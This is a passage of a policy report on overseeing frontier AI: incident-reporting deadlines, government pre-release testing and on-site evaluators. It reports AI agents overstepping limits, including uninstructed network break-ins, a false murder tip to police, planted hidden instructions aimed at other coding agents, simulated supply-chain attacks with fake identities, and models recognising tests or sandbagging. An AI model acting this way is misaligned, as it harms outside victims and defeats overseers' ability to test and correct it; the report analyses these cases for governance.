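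They propose requiring companies to report events that are likely to change what officials believe about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. Such a rule is broader but vaguer, so they want an agency to have the power to clarify it by regulation and update it as some kinds of incident become familiar. They would accept a wide definition because the reports are short, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. The company could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

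They also think many events like the Hugging Face attack could go into periodic reports instead of urgent ones. That may be fast enough for officials studying trends, but not for a victim. A company that learns its agents are inside someone else's network should tell the owner that day, even if its report to the regulator is due later.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

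- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

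The five-day rule fits the Hugging Face attack much better than the American definition does, because it doesn't require the developer to decide whether its agents deceived anyone. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. A dispute could still arise over whether a breach was "serious" or whether the rule covers an unreleased model that its developer tests in California. A near miss or a false tip in a spam folder probably wouldn't count.

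American officials could benefit from these reports too. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them.

### What Washington asked for in October

On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false tip, the SI Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, said the process was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the announcement didn't set out how officials would check compliance or what they would do to a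 company that didn't report an incident. No law backs the demand, so compliance depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

The meaning of "immediately" is also unclear. Anthropic told the SI Force on 9 October about incidents it had discovered in late September, but the task force had existed for only five days by then. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic also notified each agency involved, and that its public report left out the names of outside parties because some had asked not to be named.

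A week later, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect American networks from attack.) Its main contribution is to define a control incident as an event in which an AI agent, uninstructed, takes significant actions that break the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is treated as an ordinary cybersecurity matter, because someone did instruct the agent.

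This definition easily covers the Hugging Face attack. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says it probably covers the visa forms too. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The model's instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. Still, any sensible operator would have expected a model not to send the police invented evidence, so the model broke an implicit limit. Whether a tip that no detective read was "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the agencies have left a system for scoring severity to future work.

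National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also summarises the guidance on what companies must keep so that people can learn from an incident. Companies should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it used and how it reasoned. They should save the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. People should check the key facts, with help from models outside the family that caused the incident, since a model might be unreliable when assessing related models.

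The company then investigates why the agent acted as it did and what made this possible (a root-cause analysis), and writes an after-action report. Before restarting its agents, it should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. If the incident happened during training, the company must also avoid fixing it in a way that makes future misbehaviour harder to detect.

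According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies say companies should first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and meet their legal reporting duties. They invite companies to then share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

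If companies followed this guidance, it would probably reduce the long delays more than any reporting deadline would, because it recommends close monitoring of agents while they work. It also recommends that developers notify affected organisations and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams, so the complaint in TechRadar's article that it offers those organisations nothing is partly unfair. But it has no advice for an agency like Services Australia on how to recognise an AI agent in its own records or where to send a question about one.

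Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a firmer proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June 2026, before the public knew of any of the six cases. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. The department would tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. The law's coverage would therefore be easier to update than SB 53's fixed definition, but companies could use the consultation to push for a high threshold.

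The Medicare case roughly illustrates the differences. The table assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents, and that each rule applied to it.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Latest date in the Medicare case | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | 72 hours | 15 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
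| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | 19 August | Commerce Department |
| SI Force demand | Immediately | 12 August | SI Force |
| October guidance | None fixed | None | Affected parties; then CAISSI and the NSA, voluntarily |
| What OpenAI did | | 10 September | Services Australia |

Every deadline that has a date falls at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but none of the rules that set those deadlines requires a report to Australia. Australia would have relied on the American or European official who received the report to pass it on. A duty to notify victims is more useful to a foreign government than a duty to notify the developer's home regulator.

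The American rules may soon change. In mid-October, according to Hoefer, the SI Force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents. Jay Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, and its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its standard guide to handling computer incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

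### Candour and lawsuits

A good incident report explains what failed, when staff first knew and which precautions they had skipped. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. The National Law Review article notes that the October guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court. The article advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. If many companies follow this advice, their reports to governments could omit the most useful findings.

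Some invented figures show how far this could tempt a company to stay silent. Suppose a candid report would cost it $20 million in lawsuits. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it pays the $20 million plus a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below about 95% (20 ÷ 21). With the $600 million fine that a company with $20 billion in revenue could face in Europe, that chance would have to be below about 3% (20 ÷ 620).

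The example leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to decide whether companies disclose incidents, because in 2026 they disclosed many that no law clearly required them to report. Most of those had done little harm, though, and a company might behave differently after an incident that killed someone. The law is also unsettled. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information, which doesn't obviously cover a company whose model did so without instructions. Clayton's own view is stricter: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

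Aviation has dealt with the same problem for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's history of aviation safety reporting, it had no way to warn TWA.

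Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and close calls in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes lessons from the reports. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 00-46, the regulator normally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, it wasn't deliberate, and it involved no crime or accident. Aircraft operators must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the confidential programme gives no protection in those cases.

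A similar division could work for AI, with mandatory reports for incidents that affect outsiders and confidential reports for near misses. The October guidance defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach a hospital's network and be blocked. Hoefer writes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, also recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

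Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents and show which safeguards are under strain. But a developer that carries out billions of runs may have thousands of them, which could be too many to report one by one. A regular count by type, with details of the few most surprising, would probably be more useful. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal reports of qualifying incidents to a government body from a continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments.

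Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only five major frontier developers, so a distinctive incident could identify the company even if the report didn't name it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports as well as anonymise them, which might work for routine near misses. For unusual ones, confidentiality would depend on who receives the report and what they are allowed to do with it.

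Like NASA in aviation, CAISSI has no power to punish companies, but the SI Force includes consumer protection officials, and an FTC spokesman delivered its demand for disclosure. A company might hesitate to report an embarrassing near miss to a body that works so closely with its possible prosecutor. Congress could reduce this fear with a narrow safe harbour that keeps near-miss reports, but not the underlying logs, out of court. There is a precedent in aviation, where federal law keeps the Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

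## What can government testers learn from examining a model?

A company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked some of their agents' break-ins for weeks or months. Government testers can examine a model themselves, and may find something the developer missed or never thought to test. But in most countries the developer decides which version they get, how much of it they can see and how long they have to test it.

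### From agreement to report

No law in the United States or Britain requires a developer to provide an unreleased model for testing, so an evaluation there begins with an agreement between the government and the developer. They agree on which version the testers will get and for how long, which dangers the testers will look for, and who may read the results. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model when it checks compliance or investigates a systemic risk. Testers usually reach the model through a private connection to the company's servers, so the weights stay on those servers.

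The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A model does much better on a long task if it has a command line, somewhere to keep notes and permission to try again, so testers write software, called a scaffold, that supplies these. They also decide how many tokens the model may use.

The UK's AI Security Institute allows models 2.5 million tokens per task on its standard set of hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit. If the testers had kept the limit, they would have recorded a weakness that disappears when an attacker uses more tokens.

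Hacking tests are fairly easy to score, because the model either gets in or it doesn't. To relate the scores to human work, UK AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. From this it calculated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Answers about biological weapons are harder to score, because graders have to judge whether a plan would work without anyone carrying it out.

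Finally, the testers report their results so that the developer can fix weaknesses before release and the agencies that protect hospitals or power grids can start preparing. Testers usually can't stop a release, so their findings protect people only if the company or another part of the government acts on them.

### How deep the testers can look

Testers with the least access see only the model's answers, with every safeguard on, as a customer would. If they extract working instructions for a nerve agent, they have proved that the public product is dangerous. If the model refuses, they have learned little about what it can do, and someone else may later find a way past the safeguards. This access is suitable for testing safeguards but poor for measuring abilities.

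Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it would do for someone who got past the filters or stole the weights. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The results overstate the danger from the product on sale, because its users face the filters. Officials therefore need to test models without safeguards to learn how bad a failure of the safeguards would be, and with safeguards to learn how likely a failure is.

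Neither test explains why a model failed or misbehaved. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read all of the reasoning may find that the model failed because a tool was broken, or that it failed on purpose. But the written reasoning is an incomplete record of what the model computes, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

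The deepest access includes the model's internals, the patterns of numbers that form inside it while it works. Researchers can look for a pattern that tends to appear when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model's system card reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed such patterns. Nobody could have learned this from the model's ordinary answers. The methods are still new, and testers need either the weights or substantial help from the company to use them. NIST does not say whether CAISI's staff can see the reasoning or internals of the models they test.

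### What Britain's testers found

UK AISI publishes unusually detailed results. Its best-known test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, and it lets a model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

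Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an attack on the computers that control industrial machinery, and no model had completed it before.

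Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as that between 3 and 6 in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Ten failures out of ten would also be weak evidence of safety, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

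Even the lower score would matter to a company with a badly protected network. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts would cost at most $5,000 with a model priced at $5 per million output tokens, which is what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.1 Terra.

However, the simulated network was an easy target because no staff were watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but says it can't tell how the model would do against good defences. The first version got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure there is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial machinery.

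Government testers can also compare unreleased models from companies that wouldn't share them with each other. UK AISI has 95 shorter hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap is too small to show which model was better, but officials could infer that two companies, and perhaps soon a third, had reached about the same level. A ministry that had heard only from Anthropic might have planned for just one dangerous model, held by a careful company.

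Repeated testing also shows how fast abilities are growing. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. These models solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the institute can no longer measure them well with that set and is building harder tasks with active defences.

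### When testers and developer disagree

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, for example when an attacker puts malicious code into a free component that thousands of companies use. UK AISI ran a simulation in which a model could mount such an attack without being asked, against targets outside its task. The testers used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

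OpenAI's own test of overstepping, built after the Hugging Face attack, had given the opposite ranking, because Astra never went for a forbidden target. Both results can be true, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the kind of behaviour seen in the attack, whereas UK AISI's test offered a different temptation.

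OpenAI disclosed the findings of independent tests of this kind in Astra's system card but left them out of its launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In those tests, Astra invented fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without getting it. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize them.

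This disagreement is probably more useful to an official than either score alone. It suggests that Astra's good behaviour depends on the situation, so a bank that wants to let Astra work unsupervised should test it on the bank's own tasks first. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered this before release without access to the model.

### Testing has its own victims

The UK AI Security Institute also caused an incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

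The agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI coding systems. They also left accounts that later agents could reuse. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so they did not break out of a closed environment. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real-world harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (Willison (2026)).

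About 8% of the runs therefore went wrong in this way, at a public body that specialises in such tests. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the activity had taken place over parts of four days. Cutting off the internet would have prevented all 19 actions but made the test less realistic. A simulated internet, like the one in the supply-chain test, avoids most of the danger but takes longer to build and may look artificial to the model. The testers also learned something about Mythos 5 from the incident, but that doesn't excuse the risk to people who had never agreed to take part. If governments test more models, they should expect to meet the standards they set for companies, including live monitoring and prompt warnings to anyone affected.

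### The American arrangement

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and both companies renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. This administration renamed the centre, and a future one could close it just as easily because no statute gives it a permanent legal basis.

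The count of more than 40 completed assessments doesn't show how thorough they were or whether any developer changed a model because of one. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

A government can add the most to a company's own work through classified testing. Suppose intelligence officers know which mistakes have stopped terrorists from making a particular poison. They can check whether a model would correct those mistakes. The company's staff can't run that check without the secret, and the government has good reason not to share it. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback on them.

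President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second route through the NSA, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which the NSA's director labels a model as covered. Developers who take part can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

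Only hacking ability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers wouldn't qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because it is classified. One advantage of this secrecy is that developers can't tune a model to fall just below the threshold.

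Earlier drafts of the scheme were stricter. One would have made the review compulsory, and a later one had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Section 3(c) of the final order bars reading the section as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

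The White House announced in August that the framework was ready but kept its contents secret. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Two releases in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went beyond "voluntary" measures. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and followed researchers' claims that they could get around the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter barred access for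 "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as quoted in The National.

Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It complained that the government had cited only a vague risk, and said nobody had shown it any way around the safeguards, even a narrow one, that led to a harmful result. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with their own concerns. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and the whole shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

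Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 is for the general public and Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. The government cleared Mythos 5 first, for a few known users, while Fable 5 was still awaiting clearance. This sequence makes sense if officials worried more about who might get past the safeguards than about what the system could do. The executive order provides for a measure of hacking ability, which wouldn't have addressed that worry.

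On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had already shown the government the models and what they could do. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers". OpenAI called the step temporary and argued that such a process shouldn't become permanent, because it keeps useful tools from developers and defenders. The restricted rollout lasted two weeks.

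Section 3(c) did not prevent either intervention. It limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. A developer that had just seen a rival lose its two best models would hesitate to refuse a request. De Mooy suggests that companies probably complied because resisting would have harmed them more.

The public record doesn't show what part testing played in either case. The government published no result that would explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable 19 days later. Officials may have had strong evidence that they couldn't reveal, or Anthropic may have fixed a real weakness. The episodes show that a government can restrict a model within a day, but it is much harder to judge whether the government had learned enough from testing to restrict the right one.

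### A compulsory review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to replace this improvised arrangement with a legal duty. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write rules for the models the bill covers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be broader than the one in the executive order.

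The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, whereas under OpenAI's proposal CAISI could only recommend changes. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. This protects developers from endless review, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default, especially in its busiest months.

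Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Critics of the voluntary scheme could welcome the bill because it sets a timetable and is mandatory for the developers it covers. Developers could object that an intelligence agency would control the release of commercial products, and foreign customers may not like a product that the NSA had access to for two months before its release. It is unclear from MeriTalk's account whether "deployment" would include a company's internal use of a model. If it doesn't, a company could use its most powerful models internally for months before having to show them to the NSA.

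### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, as a driver may slow down when he spots the examiner. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 found it more likely to suspect a test than almost any earlier Claude model.

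A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. If a model breaks into a system during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable, since a model that would break the rules in real work might follow them whenever it detects a test.

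The error can also go in the opposite direction. If Astra recognised that UK AISI's test was a simulation, it may have attacked more freely than it would have in a real situation. Similarly, an agent that has begun an exercise may treat real people as part of it, which might explain some of what happened in July.

Testers can respond by making their tests harder to recognise. UK AISI examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, according to Nexairi, and the models couldn't reliably tell the scenarios from real use. That makes the good result more credible. However, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused the work, and testers can't tell from a refusal what a model would have done had it agreed. Testers who can read a model's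 reasoning will also notice some cases in which it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### Not enough time, and the wrong version

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety tests of its newest models from months to days. The 30 days in the American order are longer than the time OpenAI gave, and are enough to run an automated test like The Last Ones many times. They are probably too few for a laboratory trial with novices, or for building a new test if the old ones turn out to be too easy.

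Testers also have to review models in quick succession. OpenAI released three models with a Critical cyber rating between early September and early November 2026. If each had received a 30-day review, the second and third reviews would have overlapped, and testers would have needed people for four other developers at the same time. CAISI has $10 million a year for all of its work. Longer reviews would also delay tools that might help defenders. If the abilities that UK AISI measures double every 4.7 months, the best models improve by about a third during a 60-day review.

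Even a thorough test covers only the version that the testers had. The AI Security Institute draws this lesson from Mythos Preview, whose later version did better on both ranges without being a new release. The Decoder notes that Anthropic also gave that later version to its partners, so an official who relied on the first report would have underestimated a model already in use. Test results can become outdated without any retraining if the company adds a tool, loosens a filter or lets the model use more tokens. Gottheimer's bill addresses this problem with a rule about substantial modifications, but somebody has to define "substantial", and usually only the developer will know that a change has happened. An easier safeguard would be to have developers rerun a fixed set of the government's tests after each change and report any large improvement.

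### Britain's access depends on Washington

UK AISI has tested models from the leading American companies since soon after it was created in 2023, always with their consent. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

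Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official who explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

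There is a reasonable case for the request, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American government systems is dangerous in any foreign hands, even friendly ones, until those flaws are fixed. But British hospitals use much of the same software, and Britain can't prepare while American officials work on their own systems. If American officials use all 30 days and the company then releases the model, British testers get it at the same time as everyone else.

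The White House backed down within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

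Britain has the best-funded government testing body in the world, yet a request with no legal force put its access in doubt. A country with a smaller institute, or none, has less to offer the companies and less influence with the US government. It can still test models once they are on sale, with the safeguards on, and it can examine any model whose weights are public. Testing an unreleased American model would require the developer's consent and, at least in September 2026, the US government's.

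## Can inspectors or auditors work inside the companies?

Testers who examine a model for 30 days see only how it was during that period. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester or official who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. An external auditor is an independent firm that checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, typically once a year. By December 2026 the White House, several states, members of Congress and some developers wanted embedded evaluators or external auditors. They disagreed about who should employ them and what should happen when they find something wrong.

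### What someone on site would notice

Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared during internal use, after Anthropic's 24-hour review, so a tester who left when the review ended would have missed it. An evaluator with access to the monitoring alerts could have read them when the staff did and told officials weeks before Anthropic published anything.

An evaluator can also watch a company make its decisions. When OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, an evaluator in the meetings would have heard which safeguards the staff considered and rejected, how sure they were, and whether anyone mentioned a launch date. Companies usually write their reports after settling such disagreements, and may leave out the arguments they rejected.

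Staff who disagree with a decision have few good ways to tell the state. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Few staff would resign over a smaller worry, such as a rushed test, but some might mention it to an evaluator they see every day. They would need to trust the evaluator first, and that would take time.

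Even on site, a handful of evaluators couldn't read all of a company's records. OpenAI had to review billions of training and test runs to find its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Evaluators would need the company's search tools and permission to run their own searches.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It normally has at least two at each of roughly 55 sites, or more than 100 in total. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The owner must also make sure that nobody warns the staff when an inspector arrives. Inspectors watch repairs, attend meetings and read the operator's own records of faults. The NRC can fine the owner or order the plant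 to shut down.

This system nearly failed to prevent a serious accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on.

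In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the agency's managers let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

### Examiners at large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks and assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest. By law its examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase.

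That year, traders in the bank's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets about whether companies would repay their debts. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office had exceeded its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank had left the office's results out of several regular reports to the OCC. Other reports showed breaches, but the examiners didn't follow up on them, and they learned from the press how serious the problem was.

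These failures can't show that resident inspection usually fails, because faults that inspectors notice and owners repair rarely become famous. But more inspectors probably wouldn't have helped much in either case, since those on site already had some of the evidence. An evaluator at an AI company would likewise need to know which signs matter, see raw records as well as the company's reports, and have someone outside who acts on a warning.

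Inspectors may find it harder to recognise signs of trouble at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. A nuclear plant's licence sets limits on things like leaks and temperatures, so an inspector can tell when the operator has broken a rule. AI evaluators have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and both they and the companies say the science is far from able to ensure that models always behave as intended.

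### What the AI companies have promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers bring in third-party evaluators with "employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's commitment went well beyond its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which a developer would engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

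In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He now wants a law to require them. OpenAI has said it is expanding its work with outside evaluators, but it doesn't appear to have announced that anyone has started work inside the company on the terms Amodei described.

METR's review of Anthropic's research speed suggests what close access can achieve, but the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. A state would therefore learn little from an embedded evaluator who could report only what the host agreed to publish. The evaluator would also need a right, or a duty, to tell officials the rest in confidence.

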